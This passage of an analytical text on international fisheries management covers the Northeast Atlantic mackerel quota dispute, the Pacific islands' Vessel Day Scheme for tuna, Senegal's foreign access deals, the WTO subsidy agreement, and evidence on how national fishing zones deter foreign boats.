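The scientific advice on catch limits has also varied a lot. For 2018, scientists cut the recommended catch by 36%, but governments cut their quotas by only 15%. Two years later the recommended catch was higher than before the cut, which probably made the next warning harder to take seriously.

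### How a large quota becomes a claim

When a government sets a large quota, its boats can sell more fish now, and the government may later cite the catch as evidence for a larger share.

Suppose a country catches 100,000 tonnes out of a million, or 10%, and expects negotiators to set its future share halfway between its old and recent shares. If it doubles its quota while the others keep theirs, it takes 18% of the larger total, and its negotiated share rises to about 14%. Under an agreed limit of 800,000 tonnes, that increase gives it about 33,000 more tonnes every year. The extra fishing harms the stock, but the other countries bear most of that loss. If every country doubles its quota, their shares stay the same and they have fewer fish to divide.

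Alaska's managers avoided this problem with halibut by ignoring recent catches when they handed out quotas, but nobody has the authority to impose such a cut-off date on the seven governments in the mackerel dispute.

The Faroe Islands are probably the best example of the tactic working. Their boats took 14,000 tonnes in 2009, or 1.9% of the total, then 71,000 tonnes in 2010 and 122,000 in 2011. In March 2014 the EU and Norway made a deal with the islands. Figures in IceNews' *Iceland sets mackerel quota* (2014) imply a Faroese quota of roughly 157,000 tonnes, eleven times the 2009 catch. Still, the fish had spread north and west, so the islands might have won a larger share without the big catches.

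Iceland was not part of that deal. The EU had pulled out of talks with Iceland in February, citing a "lack of cooperation". Iceland then set its own quota of 147,547 tonnes, which its fisheries minister called "restrained and reserved". To justify the quota, it cited studies predicting that 20–30% of the stock would be in its waters during the feeding season.

A claim of this kind depends on which months one counts. Mackerel leave Icelandic waters after feeding, so a country where they spawn or spend the winter can make a similar claim based on a different season. Dividing the catch by past landings instead favours countries with a long record in the fishery. Each government can therefore cite a reasonable principle for the share it wants, and these shares add up to more than 100%.

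### Three countries agree, then four

In June 2024 Britain, Norway and the Faroes agreed on mackerel shares among themselves. The quotas reported in IceNews' *Agreement reached for Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas between Norway, Faroe Islands, UK* (2024) add up to 72% of the catch that scientists had advised for all countries. The three countries landed 74% of the advised amount that year, close to their combined quota, but other countries landed another 47%.

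By 2025 the spawning stock had fallen to about 2.74 million tonnes. This was below the critical limit of 3.07 million, the smallest stock known to have produced good numbers of young fish. The stock had declined partly because it had become less productive, and two Norwegian scientists whom Quentin quotes treat heavy fishing as an additional cause of the decline from 2013 to 2022. For 2026 ICES advised a catch of no more than 174,357 tonnes.

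The EU asked the other members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), the RFMO for the region's high seas, to follow the advice. Most refused, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Looming mackerel crisis in North-East Atlantic as fishing states reject scientific advice*. On 15 December 2025, Britain, Norway, Iceland and the Faroes agreed on a limit of 299,010 tonnes instead. The shares below are from their *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025).

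| | Share as a coastal state | Share after trading quota | Quota for 2026, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 25.36% | 30.55% | 91,300 |
| Norway | 28.24% | 26.40% | 78,900 |
| Faroe Islands | 13.35% | 12.00% | 35,900 |
| Iceland | 12.50% | 10.50% | 31,400 |
| Total | 79.45% | 79.45% | 237,600 |

Together, these four quotas exceeded the catch advised for all countries by 36%. They left about 61,000 of the 299,010 tonnes for the EU, Greenland and Russia, whose boats landed 257,000 tonnes in 2024.

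The 299,010-tonne figure had some scientific basis. The Faroese government said it followed ICES's principle for maximum sustainable yield, a statement that WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction* calls striking. When a stock is too small, the usual rule lowers the fishing rate in proportion, which for mackerel gives exactly 299,010 tonnes. But when a stock is below the critical limit, scientists apply a stricter test and look for a catch that gives it at least an even chance of being back above the limit by the following year.

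| Catch in 2026, tonnes | Chance that the stock is below the critical limit in 2027 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 39% |
| 174,357 (the advice) | 50% |
| 299,010 (the four governments' limit) | 57% |
| 435,390 | 65% |
| 755,143 (same as the expected 2025 catch) | 79% |

So the four governments took a somewhat larger risk than scientists advised, but a much smaller one than if they had carried on as before. But the total catch in 2026 was always likely to exceed their limit. *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), an article from Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, put the expected catch at about 400,000 tonnes.

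The EU fishing industry was furious. According to Quentin, Tim Heddema of Europêche, the industry's lobby group, said the deal rewarded other countries for years of inflated quotas. His criticism fits the Faroese share but fits Iceland's less well, since Iceland accepted 12.5% after previously having 16–17%.

The four governments also asked scientists to work out what would happen if catches were 10%, 20% or 30% above the advice every year, which suggests they did not expect to stop exceeding it soon.

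### Russia's quota

Russia set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes for 2026, or 22.5% of the four governments' limit. Russia's quota and the four governments' own quotas together exceeded that limit, even without counting any catch by EU or Greenlandic boats.

In June NEAFC's other members voted to limit Russia to 1,495 tonnes in international waters, or 0.5% of the same total. Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026) gives the Commission's account. Russia objected. Other members' vessels may not refuel Russian boats that exceed the cap or take fish from them at sea, and the EU, Britain and Iceland also ban such boats from their ports. The rules did not take effect until 28 August, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026).

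The cap covers the high seas, where Russian boats have in the past taken about 90% of their mackerel. But its effect depends on Russia needing the ports and services of countries that apply the ban. The Commission says Russian vessels already transfer fish at sea in the area more than 100 times a year without proper monitoring.

The Commission blamed the state of the stock on overfishing "particularly by the Russian Federation", but catch records don't support that emphasis. Russian boats took about 10% of the mackerel caught from 2010 to 2024. Their 2026 quota was a fifth below their 2024 catch, but other countries had cut much more, so Russia's share rose sharply.

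### Both a doubling and a cut

On 30 September 2026, ICES advised a mackerel catch of up to 352,938 tonnes for 2027. Strong (2026), in *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*, reported a 102% rise from the previous year's advice, while NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) reported an 11% cut from the catch expected in 2026. Both figures are correct, and ICES gives both comparisons in its advice.

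| Reported change | New figure, tonnes | Baseline, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 77% cut for 2026 | 174,357 | 755,143, the expected 2025 catch |
| 70% cut for 2026 | 174,357 | 576,958, the advice for 2025 |
| 48% cut for 2026, by the four governments | 299,010 | 576,958, the advice for 2025 |
| 102% rise for 2027 | 352,938 | 174,357, the advice for 2026 |
| 11% cut for 2027 | 352,938 | About 397,000, the expected 2026 catch |

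The two baselines differ so much only because countries catch far more than scientists advise. The 11% cut is more useful to a skipper. The new advice is also 18% above the limit the four governments chose for 2026.

Havforskningsinstituttet puts the 2026 spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes. The stock had not doubled, but it was just above the critical limit, so the stricter test no longer applied. The institute's mackerel scientist, Are Salthaug, credits the smaller catch and a decent number of two-year-old fish. Even if countries follow the new advice, the stock has a 33% chance of being below the limit again in 2028.

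The four-country arrangement sets shares through 2028, but governments have to choose the total catch each year and left the 2027 figure to talks in the autumn of 2026. In June five of the six coastal states, all but the EU, asked for an analysis of different rebuilding rules, according to ICES's *Joint request HCRs Atlantic mackerel* (2026). In October the Scottish industry was still calling for a deal that included every coastal state.

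### What competition costs

Salenius (2021), in *Essays on International Fisheries Management*, models mackerel together with herring and blue whiting, which live in the same waters. In the model, Norway, the EU and Iceland fish all three species for 30 years. In one version they maximise their joint profit, and in the other each commits at the start to the fishing plan that suits it best, given the others' plans.

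In the model, fish stocks grow according to Schaefer's curve, prices stay constant, and the EU, Norway and Iceland discount future profits at 5% a year. All three use the same fishing technology, based on Norwegian boats, but effort costs 85% more for the EU than for Norway, and 48% less for Iceland than for Norway. Mackerel eat young herring and blue whiting, and managers either allow for this or ignore it.

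Like Newfoundland cod, mackerel gather in dense schools even when few are left, so catches fall more slowly as the stock shrinks than in the Gordon-Schaefer model. Salenius estimates that the mackerel catch from a given effort varies with the stock to the power of 0.2. If the stock halves, a boat still catches 87% as much as before, instead of 50%, so fishing stays profitable until the stock is nearly gone.

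| Profit over 30 years, billion Norwegian kroner | Norway | EU | Iceland | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, allowing for what mackerel eat | 242 | 27 | 7 | 277 |
| Cooperation, ignoring it | 207 | 14 | 6 | 226 |
| Competition, allowing for it | 87 | 44 | 24 | 154 |
| Competition, ignoring it | 83 | 41 | 21 | 145 |

Competition costs the three countries 44% of the profit if they understand the food web and 36% if they don't. It also wipes out the mackerel almost immediately.

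That has not happened in the real sea, where some 3 million tonnes remain after 16 years without a common limit. The model leaves out several things that restrain governments. Each country commits to its plan in advance, so none can respond to a neighbour's overfishing or reward its restraint. The model also has no zones, so every fleet can reach every fish. Most of the estimated effects of one species on another are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. When Salenius cut the benefit that mackerel get from eating the other species by three-quarters, cooperation that ignored the food web earned less than competition. The direction of the main result is believable, but the 44% is only a rough guide.

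### Possible remedies

The table also shows why some countries might turn down full cooperation. The joint plan gives nearly all the fishing to Norway, which gets the best prices, and leaves the EU and Iceland worse off than under competition. Norway could pay them about 34 billion kroner in compensation and still gain 122 billion. But a country can demand more compensation by threatening to catch more, so such side payments could encourage the inflated quotas they are supposed to end.

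Governments already trade quota and access to one another's waters. In the December 2025 agreement, Norway, Iceland and the Faroes together gave up 5.19 percentage points to Britain, or about 15,500 tonnes for 2026. That agreement rests on five two-country deals. By July 2026 Icelandic boats had permission to catch 6,405 tonnes, about a fifth of Iceland's share, in an area that included Norwegian waters, according to the Directorate of Fisheries' *Mackerel allocation for the 2025/2026 fishing year* (2026).

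Access can greatly affect where boats fish. In 2021, the first year after Britain left the EU's fishing arrangements, the mackerel catch in and around the North Sea fell by half, while the catch in the northern waters rose from 357,000 tonnes to 663,000. Such a sudden change probably had more to do with access than with the movement of the fish. Access swaps let boats fish where it is cheapest, but they don't reduce the total catch unless the countries also agree on a limit.

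Dividing the catch according to surveys of where mackerel live would deal with quota inflation more directly, because a country could not increase its share by fishing harder. The *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* moves slightly in this direction by calling for a yearly report on the stock's distribution. But governments would have to agree on how much each season should count, and a country would lose quota whenever the fish moved away. Surveys are also imprecise. The *IESSNS survey report 2026* (2026), on the summer survey of the Nordic seas, gives a typical error of 28% for the 2025 estimate of mackerel abundance and 17% for 2026. Averaging several years would make the shares steadier, though slower to follow a real shift.

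Buyers have some influence too. Mackerel from the region has lost its certification as sustainable, according to World Fishing's *ICES recommends huge quota cuts to Northeast Atlantic mackerel, blue whiting*. The certifier, the Marine Stewardship Council, has urged governments to agree on catch shares that follow scientific advice, in *Mackerel supplies under threat as new scientific advice recommends 77% cut*. Sturgeon's (2026) *Retailers Warn Europe’s Fishing Industry to Stop Overfishing* reports that European supermarkets called for a long-term solution in October 2026.

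The Scottish industry evidently cares what retailers think. Ian Gatt, who chairs a group of Scottish catchers and processors, told Strong he hoped retailers would recognise the progress so far. However, a buyer who judges mackerel by the state of the whole stock can't easily reward one country for fishing less, because a Scottish skipper who stays within the scientific advice still lands fish from the same depleted stock as everyone else.

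## Selling access to Pacific tuna and West African fish

Unlike the governments in the mackerel dispute, which all have fleets, many states that gained a 200-mile zone had few boats or none, and could earn money from their fish only by letting others catch them. The 1982 Convention provides for this by requiring a coastal state to offer others whatever its own boats cannot take. States usually do this through an access agreement, a contract under which foreign boats pay to fish in a state's zone.

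The price a state can charge for access depends on where else the fleet could fish. If the same fish swim through a neighbour's waters and the neighbour charges less, the boats will fish there instead. Eight Pacific island countries dealt with this by agreeing on terms among themselves, while Senegal and its neighbours mostly bargained alone.

### The tuna wars

The United States wanted a 200-mile zone for the fish off its own coast, but it refused to recognise other countries' rights over tuna. It argued that tuna travel too far for any one state to manage and that only regional organisations should regulate the catch. The argument has some merit, and in Barrett's model free seas are also better for such fish when all the countries are alike. But at the time, American boats caught most of their tuna off Chile, Ecuador and Peru. The State Department's top fisheries official wanted the allowable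 catch to go to "whoever gets there first", and the Americans would usually have been first.

The US government urged US fishing crews to ignore the zones. Coastal states fined the boats and seized their catches, and the US government repaid the owners so that they would keep fishing there. Each side had a legal reason to persist, because under customary law the coastal states would have weakened their case if they had stopped enforcing their claims, as would the United States if it had stopped defying them.

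Local fleets in the eastern Pacific grew, and the American owners tired of the conflict and moved their boats to the central and western Pacific, where it started again. In 1984 the Solomon Islands seized an American boat, the Jeanette Diana, and the United States banned imports of Solomon Islands fish, a heavy penalty for a small country. But the islands stayed united, and in 1985 Kiribati sold the Soviet Union a year's fishing access. The prospect of more such deals weakened American resolve.

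In 1987 the United States agreed to pay Pacific island states for the right to catch tuna in their zones. The treaty took effect in 1988, according to Scoop's *FFA Receives US$60 Million From The US Under Economic Assistance Agreement*. In 1991 the United States dropped the tuna exception from its own zone, which Barrett treats as the point when the law was settled.

Geography favoured the islands because most of the tuna in the western Pacific is inside the zones. *Overview of Tuna Fisheries in the Western and Central Pacific Ocean* (Vidal, Ruaia and Heather, 2026) puts the share of the 2025 catch from coastal states' waters at 86%. In the eastern Pacific, boats catch much of the tuna on the high seas, so a fleet that lost access to the zones could keep fishing outside them.

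### When it pays to keep fleets out

Barrett adds distant-water states to his model to work out when coastal states gain by excluding them. If all the coastal states close their zones, each gets rid of the distant fleets but also loses access to its neighbours' waters. With *n* coastal states, and the same costs for every fleet, closing the whole sea pays them if the number of distant-water states is at least

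(*n* − 1)(*n* + 1)*c* / (*pqK* − *cn* − *gL*).

Here *c* is the port cost, *gL* the cost of a voyage over the whole sea, and *pqK* what a boat would earn if nobody had fished there. The formula gives zero for a lone coastal state, so that state should exclude any outsider. The more coastal states there are, the more each loses by staying in its own waters, and the more outsiders it will tolerate.

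With eight coastal states, a port cost of 2, a voyage cost of 10 and unfished earnings of 100, the formula gives a threshold of 1.7 distant-water states, so two are enough to make closure worthwhile.

| Arrangement | Profit of each coastal state |
|---|---|
| Open sea, one distant-water state | 81 |
| Open sea, two distant-water states | 67 |
| Open sea, four distant-water states | 48 |
| Outsiders excluded, each coastal state confined to its own zone | 71 |
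| Outsiders excluded, coastal states share their waters | 100 |
| The same, with total fishing held to a sole owner's level | 253 |

With two, three or four distant-water states, the coastal states gain from closure but the distant-water states lose more. Total profit rises only when there are five or more. Barrett mentions the last two arrangements in a footnote, as outcomes coastal states could achieve if they cooperated.

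The model does not include the sale of access. A government with no tuna boats earns nothing from its zone if nobody fishes there, and even one with boats may earn more by charging a foreign fleet that has lower costs. A government that sells access needs a way to limit the number of foreign boats and to stop its neighbours from undercutting its fees.

### How the Vessel Day Scheme works

The eight states are the Federated States of Micronesia, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Nauru, Palau, Papua New Guinea, the Solomon Islands and Tuvalu. They call themselves the Parties to the Nauru Agreement (PNA), after their 1982 treaty. Most of the tuna in their waters is skipjack, a small species that is usually canned. Purse seiners, which circle a school with a net and close it underneath, catch nearly all of it.

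In 2007 the members began replacing annual licences with a scheme that sells fishing by the day. PNA's *Palau Arrangement for the Management of the Western Pacific Fishery as Amended* (2025) contains the current rules. Each year the members set the total number of days that all licensed purse seiners may fish in their zones. According to the Republic of Kiribati's *Fishing License Revenues in Kiribati* (2026), the total has been 44,033 days since 2017.

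The members then divide the days using a confidential formula, which Kiribati says reflects how much tuna each zone holds and how much past fishing took place there. Each government can sell its days to any fleet, but not below an agreed minimum price. RNZ (2013) reported an increase in the minimum from $5,500 to $6,500 a day, and Saving Seafood gives $8,000 for 2015 and 2016. Many fleets pay more. American boats were due to pay $12,600 a day under a one-year deal, up from $9,380.

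A satellite unit on each boat reports its position at least once an hour. A day spent searching for fish counts as a fishing day even if the crew never sets the net, though owners can claim back days they lose to storms or breakdowns. A boat shorter than 50 metres uses half a fishing day for each day it fishes, and one longer than 80 metres uses one and a half.

A government that goes over its share loses days the next year. If the excess is 100 days or more, it loses 120% of the excess, so a country that oversold by 150 days would lose 180. Unused days expire at the end of the year.

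Members can also transfer some or all of their days to one another, which they need to be able to do because the tuna move. In El Niño years, when the central and eastern Pacific warms, skipjack spread east into Kiribati's waters. In La Niña years the boats follow them west towards Papua New Guinea. A country whose fish have left can pass its unsold days to a neighbour that has buyers for them. The mackerel countries have no comparable system, so they fought over the shares when their fish moved.

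The cap on days helps hold the agreement together by giving the eight sellers less reason to undercut one another. A member that can sell all its days at $8,000 gains nothing by selling them at $6,000. It has a reason to charge less only when some days would otherwise go unsold, and then it can offer them to another member. The fleets also have few good alternatives. The European Union resisted the day scheme in talks with Kiribati that stalled in 2017, but accepted it in 2023.

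### Closing the pockets

Several patches of high seas lie between the island zones. A boat could buy a few days of fishing in the zones and spend the rest of its time in these pockets, catching the same tuna for free. No state can close the high seas to another country's boats, so in 2008 the eight members made staying out of the pockets a condition of the license to fish in their zones.

The table uses logbook figures from the *Catch and Effort Data Summaries* (2026) of the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC), the RFMO for the region's tuna. The four distant-water fleets are those of Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States.

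| Purse seine days | PNA zones | High seas, four distant-water fleets | High seas, PNA members' fleets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 32,977 | 6,379 | 1,516 |
| 2010 | 44,158 | 699 | 254 |
| 2015 | 30,885 | 2,206 | 3,093 |
| 2025 | 32,745 | 322 | 2,742 |

In 2010 the four fleets almost stopped fishing on the high seas, while fishing inside the zones rose by about 11,000 days. The closure seems to have moved boats into waters where the islands could charge them, without reducing total fishing much. The licence condition can't explain the whole shift, because the commission itself closed two high-seas pockets that year and later capped the distant-water fleets' days on the high seas.

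More of the island members' own boats have since fished on the high seas, where the commission sets no such cap for them. In 2025 they fished more than eight times as many high-seas days as the four distant-water fleets, or between three and four times as many if the American boats that the United States now assigns to American Samoa are counted with those fleets. The recorded numbers of days fished inside the zones after 2010 are probably too low, since crews have increasingly logged searching as travel.

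### What the islands earn

The Republic of Kiribati reports that the PNA members' combined earnings rose from $160 million in 2010 to $502 million in 2024. The 2024 figure may cover more countries, because Scoop's *Forum Leaders Updated On Pacific Fisheries And Security Cooperation To Protect Tuna* gives roughly the same amount for all 17 members of the Pacific Islands Forum Fisheries Agency (FFA). The increase is large either way, and Kiribati's own revenue rose from generally below 50 million Australian dollars a year before 2012 to 210 million in 2024.

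| Kiribati's zone | Tuna catch, tonnes | Value of the catch | Fees as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 690,000 | $1,030 million | 15.4% |
| 2022 | 238,000 | $448 million | 21.4% |
| 2023 | 590,000 | $1,143 million | 12.7% |
| 2024 | 260,000 | $444 million | 29.8% |

The share was highest in 2024 because the value of the catch fell by 61% from the year before, while Kiribati's fishing revenue fell by 2%. A fleet that pays by the day takes most of the risk of a bad season and most of the gain from a good one. Avoiding that risk is worth a lot to a government that got more than 70% of its revenue from fishing for several years after 2014.

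American payments to the islands no longer depend only on fishing. A linked assistance agreement promises the islands $60 million a year for ten years, up from $21 million. *Pacific Island parties receive $50.4 million under US Tuna Treaty* (Ganivatu, 2026) reported the second payment of 2026. Some of this money is better understood as payment for good relations in a region where China is also active, so the amount is a poor measure of what the tuna are worth.

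Many of the boats have changed flags too. The four main distant-water fleets had 163 purse seiners in the region in 1992 and 70 in 2024. Vidal and colleagues count 167 in the Pacific island fleets in 2025. Scoop reports that the FFA members' fleets now take 61% of the value of the catch in Pacific waters, up from 38% a decade earlier.

These figures overstate the change, because the island fleets include chartered boats and some that foreign owners reflagged. FFA itself says that much of the tuna's value still ends up elsewhere. Almost 90% of the region's catch goes to Thailand for processing. But more than 26,000 Pacific islanders work in the tuna industry, 19% more than in 2015.

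### The tuna and the unit of a day

Skipjack are in good condition. The latest assessment shows a fairly stable spawning stock since about 2010, and Ligaiula, reporting on the commission's 2025 scientific meeting, wrote that it was near its target. The scheme may be only partly responsible, because skipjack grow and breed quickly and the members set the limit close to the 2010 level of fishing. It probably did more to prevent an increase in fishing than to reduce it.

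The health of the other tuna stocks is less certain. PINA, a Pacific news service, reported the FFA's view that all four main tuna stocks are healthy. In August 2026, however, the commission's scientists could not agree on a new assessment of bigeye, a larger and more valuable tuna that purse seiners catch along with skipjack. WCPFC's *Outcomes Document* (2026) describes two competing sets of model runs. Both suggest that the stock is not overfished on average, but the estimated risk that it has fallen below the safe limit is 19% in one set and 24% in the other. The last assessment that the scientists accepted contained an error. The scientists also postponed their review of yellowfin until 2027.

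The scheme limits fishing days, but the state of the tuna stock depends on how many fish are killed. An owner who has paid for a day wants to catch as much as possible in it. If boats improve by 2% a year, after 16 years they catch 37% more per day, and 44,033 days yield as much as about 60,000 did at the start. Fisheries scientists call this effort creep. The counting rules discourage owners from building very long boats, but a 79-metre boat with bigger holds still uses only one day for each day it fishes.

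In *Examining Indicators of Effort Creep in the WCPO Purse Seine Fishery*, Hamer and Teears (2026) looked for signs of this. Crews still set their nets slightly less than once a day on average, and neither the catch per set nor the catch per day has clearly risen since the scheme began. Catches around floating objects rose earlier, from 1990 to about 2007, as crews started putting out their own drifting rafts, which attract tuna, and following them by satellite.

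A steady catch rate could still hide creep, as it did off Newfoundland, if better boats were making up for fewer fish, so Hamer and Teears also divided the catch per day by the estimated size of the skipjack stock. With the 2022 stock assessment, this measure rose by about 2% a year. With the 2025 assessment, it doesn't rise at all in the PNA zones. The newer result is reassuring, but it comes from a revised stock estimate and could change back with another revision. Under the scheme's rules, members are to act if creep appears, for example by limiting the size of holds.

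### Senegal and its neighbours

People in Senegal eat much of what their boats catch. The most important fish is sardinella, a small oily species that migrates along the coast between Senegal and the countries to its north and south. Seven states from Mauritania to Sierra Leone, including Cabo Verde, set up a joint fisheries commission in 1985. It has drafted minimum conditions for foreign access, but its members have no common fishing cap or minimum price, and each government sells its own licences.

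Suppose four countries share a stock, and each licence sold to a foreign fleet earns the seller $30 million but reduces the value of future catches by $100 million, spread evenly over all four. The seller loses only $25 million, so it sells. If all four sell, each earns $30 million and loses $100 million. If one refuses while the other three sell, it gives up the fee and still loses $75 million. A cap on total fishing, such as the Pacific limit on fishing days, prevents this.

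Senegal signed its first access agreement with the European Economic Community in 1979. The last protocol, which set the terms from 2019 to 2024, let European boats take 10,000 tonnes of tuna and 1,750 tonnes of hake a year but did not include sardinella. The EU paid €1.7 million a year, more than half of it to support Senegal's fisheries policy, and boat owners were to pay about €1.35 million.

Belhabib, Sumaila and colleagues (2015), in *Euros vs. Yuan*, estimated that between 2000 and 2010 the EU paid about 8% of the value of its catch in West Africa, and China about 4%. Kiribati has received 13% to 30%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the West African estimates include unreported catches and cover earlier years. The last Senegalese deal also looks better by weight. If the boats took exactly the agreed tonnage, Senegal received about €260 a tonne, close to what Kiribati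 earned in 2023, though Senegal had much less tuna to sell. European taxpayers paid more than half of the bill, which made the fish cheap for the boat owners.

Chinese access is harder to judge because the contracts are often secret and the payment may come as a factory or a harbour. In 2011 Mauritania approved a 25-year agreement that gave a Chinese company, Poly Hondone, fishing rights in return for investment on shore. In Senegal, Chinese boats have worked mainly through local companies since the 1980s.

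A joint venture of this kind puts a foreign-owned boat under the Senegalese flag. The boat counts as national, so it needs no access agreement and fishes under the rules for local vessels. Some European owners did the same after an earlier EU protocol lapsed in 2006. The Environmental Justice Foundation, a campaign group, estimated in 2025 that foreign interests, mostly Spanish and Chinese, controlled 43.7% of Senegal's licensed industrial boats. Reflagging has also enlarged the Pacific fleets, but a purse seiner that changes flag there still has its fishing days counted.

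Some boats fish illegally and pay nothing. Doumbouya and colleagues (2017) estimated that illegal fishing cost six West African countries $2.3 billion a year, and that those countries recovered only about $13 million through enforcement. Because illegal fishing is hidden, the estimate of its cost could be far off, but even a tenth of that sum would far exceed what the EU paid Senegal. In 2015 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised the West African commission that flag states must take proper care to stop their boats from fishing illegally in other states' zones, but this opinion did not provide Senegal with more patrol boats.

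In March 2024 Bassirou Diomaye Faye won Senegal's presidency after promising to review the fishing agreements. That May the government published a list of the industrial boats it had licensed, as fishermen's groups had demanded for years. The same month the European Commission gave Senegal a "yellow card", a formal warning that it was not doing enough against illegal fishing. The EU cited these failings when it declined to renew the protocol. Its boats had to leave when the protocol expired on 17 November 2024.

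The EU boats' departure was unlikely to help the canoe crews who had campaigned against foreign boats much, because the EU boats had mostly caught tuna offshore and the reflagged trawlers stayed. Senegal had taken a step more relevant to the crews in 2012, when a new government cancelled the licences of 29 foreign trawlers that were catching sardinella and similar fish. Sardinella did not recover, partly because they still crossed into the waters of countries that licensed trawlers, as well as factories that grind fish into meal for export.

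Senegal's own canoes land most of the country's catch, and the government has never effectively limited their number. Foreign boats take fish that local crews could have caught, and trawlers sometimes destroy the crews' nets. But even without foreign boats, the fishery would still be open-access. As catches have fallen, some fishermen have used their canoes to carry migrants to the Canary Islands, or have made the trip as migrants themselves.

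### Who pays for the fuel

Distant-water fleets burn a lot of fuel travelling to other continents, and governments often cover part of the cost. Barrett notes that these fleets also benefit from weak labour protection and sometimes from forced labour. *The economics of fishing the high seas* (Sala et al., 2018) calculates that without subsidies as much as 54% of the high-seas grounds in use would be unprofitable at the current rate of fishing.

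If a day's fishing brings in $20,000 and costs $21,000, including $6,000 for fuel, the owner would lose $1,000 and so keeps the boat in port. If the government pays half the fuel bill, the owner makes $2,000 a day and sends the boat out. A grant towards building the boat has a similar effect but lasts longer, because an owner who already has a boat will use it whenever a trip covers its running costs.

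Who gains from the subsidy depends on how the coastal state sells access. In the Pacific the number of fishing days is fixed, so subsidised fleets can only bid up the price, and the islands receive part of the money from Asian or American taxpayers. Where a government sells licences without a firm limit, a subsidy brings in more boats until fish become too scarce for the trip to be profitable.

Murtazashvili (2023), in *Elinor Ostrom on the High Seas*, writes that China subsidises its distant-water boats and places no restrictions on what they catch. The second claim is too broad, because China imposes seasonal closures on squid fishing. Subsidies are among the few parts of the problem that the fleets' own governments could change without anyone else's consent. Each government is reluctant to cut them alone, because its boats would be at a disadvantage against boats from countries that kept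 subsidising.

In June 2022, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) adopted an Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies that forbids three kinds of subsidy. It came into force on 15 September 2025 for the members that had accepted it, including China, the EU, Japan and the United States.

| Forbidden subsidy | What limits the ban |
|---|---|
| To a boat or operator that has fished illegally | A coastal state, flag state or RFMO must first establish the offence |
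| For fishing an overfished stock | A government may still pay if it has measures in place to rebuild the stock |
| For fishing on the high seas where no RFMO has authority | Most of the high seas has an RFMO for the main species |

The first ban gives a country like Senegal some new leverage. If Senegal catches a subsidised trawler fishing without a licence and follows a fair procedure, the government that subsidises the trawler must suspend the subsidy for a time. But Senegal still has to catch the trawler, and Murtazashvili points out that the agreement does nothing to improve enforcement at sea. The third ban seems to apply directly to the squid boats at mile 201 off Argentina.

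The agreement does not restrict most fuel subsidies. A government may keep paying for fuel and new boats if the fishing is legal and nobody has found the stock to be overfished, and many stocks off West Africa lack a reliable assessment. Payments from one government to another for fishing access also do not count as subsidies under the agreement, so the EU could pay most of a boat owner's access costs, as it did in Senegal.

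WTO members postponed rules on the broader subsidies, which enlarge fleets or cut their running costs, to a second agreement that they failed to conclude in 2024. India was among the countries that objected, arguing that the draft favoured rich countries with large industrial fleets. If members have not adopted fuller rules by September 2029, the first agreement will lapse unless they decide to keep it.

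## What global data show about national fishing zones

Many of the fisheries described so far may not be typical, because they are well known for having been fought over by countries or for a policy that worked unusually well. Larger datasets, which cover hundreds of stocks or fishing across the whole ocean, give good evidence that some zones keep foreign boats out, and fairly good evidence that stocks do worse when more countries share them. It is much harder to tell whether the sea holds more fish than it would without the zones.

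### Fishing on either side of the line

Englander (2021), in *Empirical Essays on Natural Resource Exploitation*, tested whether national zones deter foreign boats, in a study first published in 2019. The study used position data broadcast by vessels' transponders, since a boat's movements reveal when it is fishing. Englander took the fishing from 2012 to 2016 within 50 kilometres of the lines between national zones and the high seas, divided the water into strips one kilometre wide, and looked for a sudden change at the line. A 200-mile boundary usually runs through open water, and depth, water temperature and plankton growth do not jump there, so a jump in fishing probably comes from the zone.

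| Boats | Fishing just inside the zone, compared with just outside |
|---|---|
| All boats | 75% lower |
| Foreign boats with no right to fish in the zone | 81% lower |
| Foreign boats with an access agreement | 25% higher |
| The coastal state's own boats | 43% higher |

Foreign boats without access to the national zone did about 80% of all the fishing in these waters. Nearly all of their fishing was legal because it took place on the high-seas side. Satellite images from 2017 also showed 75% less fishing just inside the zone's boundary than just outside it among boats that fish under bright lights, mostly for squid.

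Ten of the 178 regions in Englander's study account for 97% of the total effect. They lie off Peru, Argentina, Canada, Norway, Iceland, the Marshall Islands, and the Faroe and Falkland Islands. Some countries' zones were divided into several regions, so the Atlantic and Pacific parts of the American zone, for example, count separately. Another 56 regions had a small effect. In 83 regions, foreign boats without access fished slightly more just inside the line than just outside. These include most African zones, according to *Are unauthorized foreign vessels deterred from fishing inside Exclusive Economic Zones?*, Englander's shorter summary of the study. The remaining 29 regions had too little foreign fishing nearby to measure an effect.

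The regions that deterred foreign boats were mostly those with the most plankton growth near the boundary, which Englander uses as a rough measure of how valuable the fishing is. This makes sense if governments patrol only where the fish are worth more than the patrols cost. But the 97% figure is based on hours of fishing, so it partly reflects where foreign fleets gather. A zone with few boats outside it can contribute almost nothing to the total, even if it keeps them all out.

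Some boats switch off their transponders, but Englander checked where this happens and concluded that it does not explain the drop. Secret access contracts are a harder problem. A boat that paid for access under an unpublished deal could be counted as unauthorised, which may explain part of the apparent failure off Africa. Englander found similar results for fleets from countries with and without public agreements, which makes the global figure somewhat more credible but is weaker evidence about any one zone. The study also covers only a strip at the zones' outer edge, so it excludes trawlers working close to Senegal's shore.

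Less foreign fishing inside an EEZ boundary does not mean that there are more fish there. Comparing fishing on both sides of the boundary works because the water and the fish are much the same on each, so it cannot show whether the stock is healthier on one side.

This comparison also cannot show where the excluded boats went. Suppose 100 boats are split evenly between the two sides of a line, and a new zone drives out 40 of the 50 inside. If those 40 go home, there is 80% less fishing just inside the line than just outside. If they move just outside, there is 89% less, even though the total amount of fishing has not changed. Englander's result held up without the water nearest the line, where displaced boats would be most likely to gather. That test cannot rule out that boats moved to another country's waters or another ocean.

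### Whose boats fish within 200 miles

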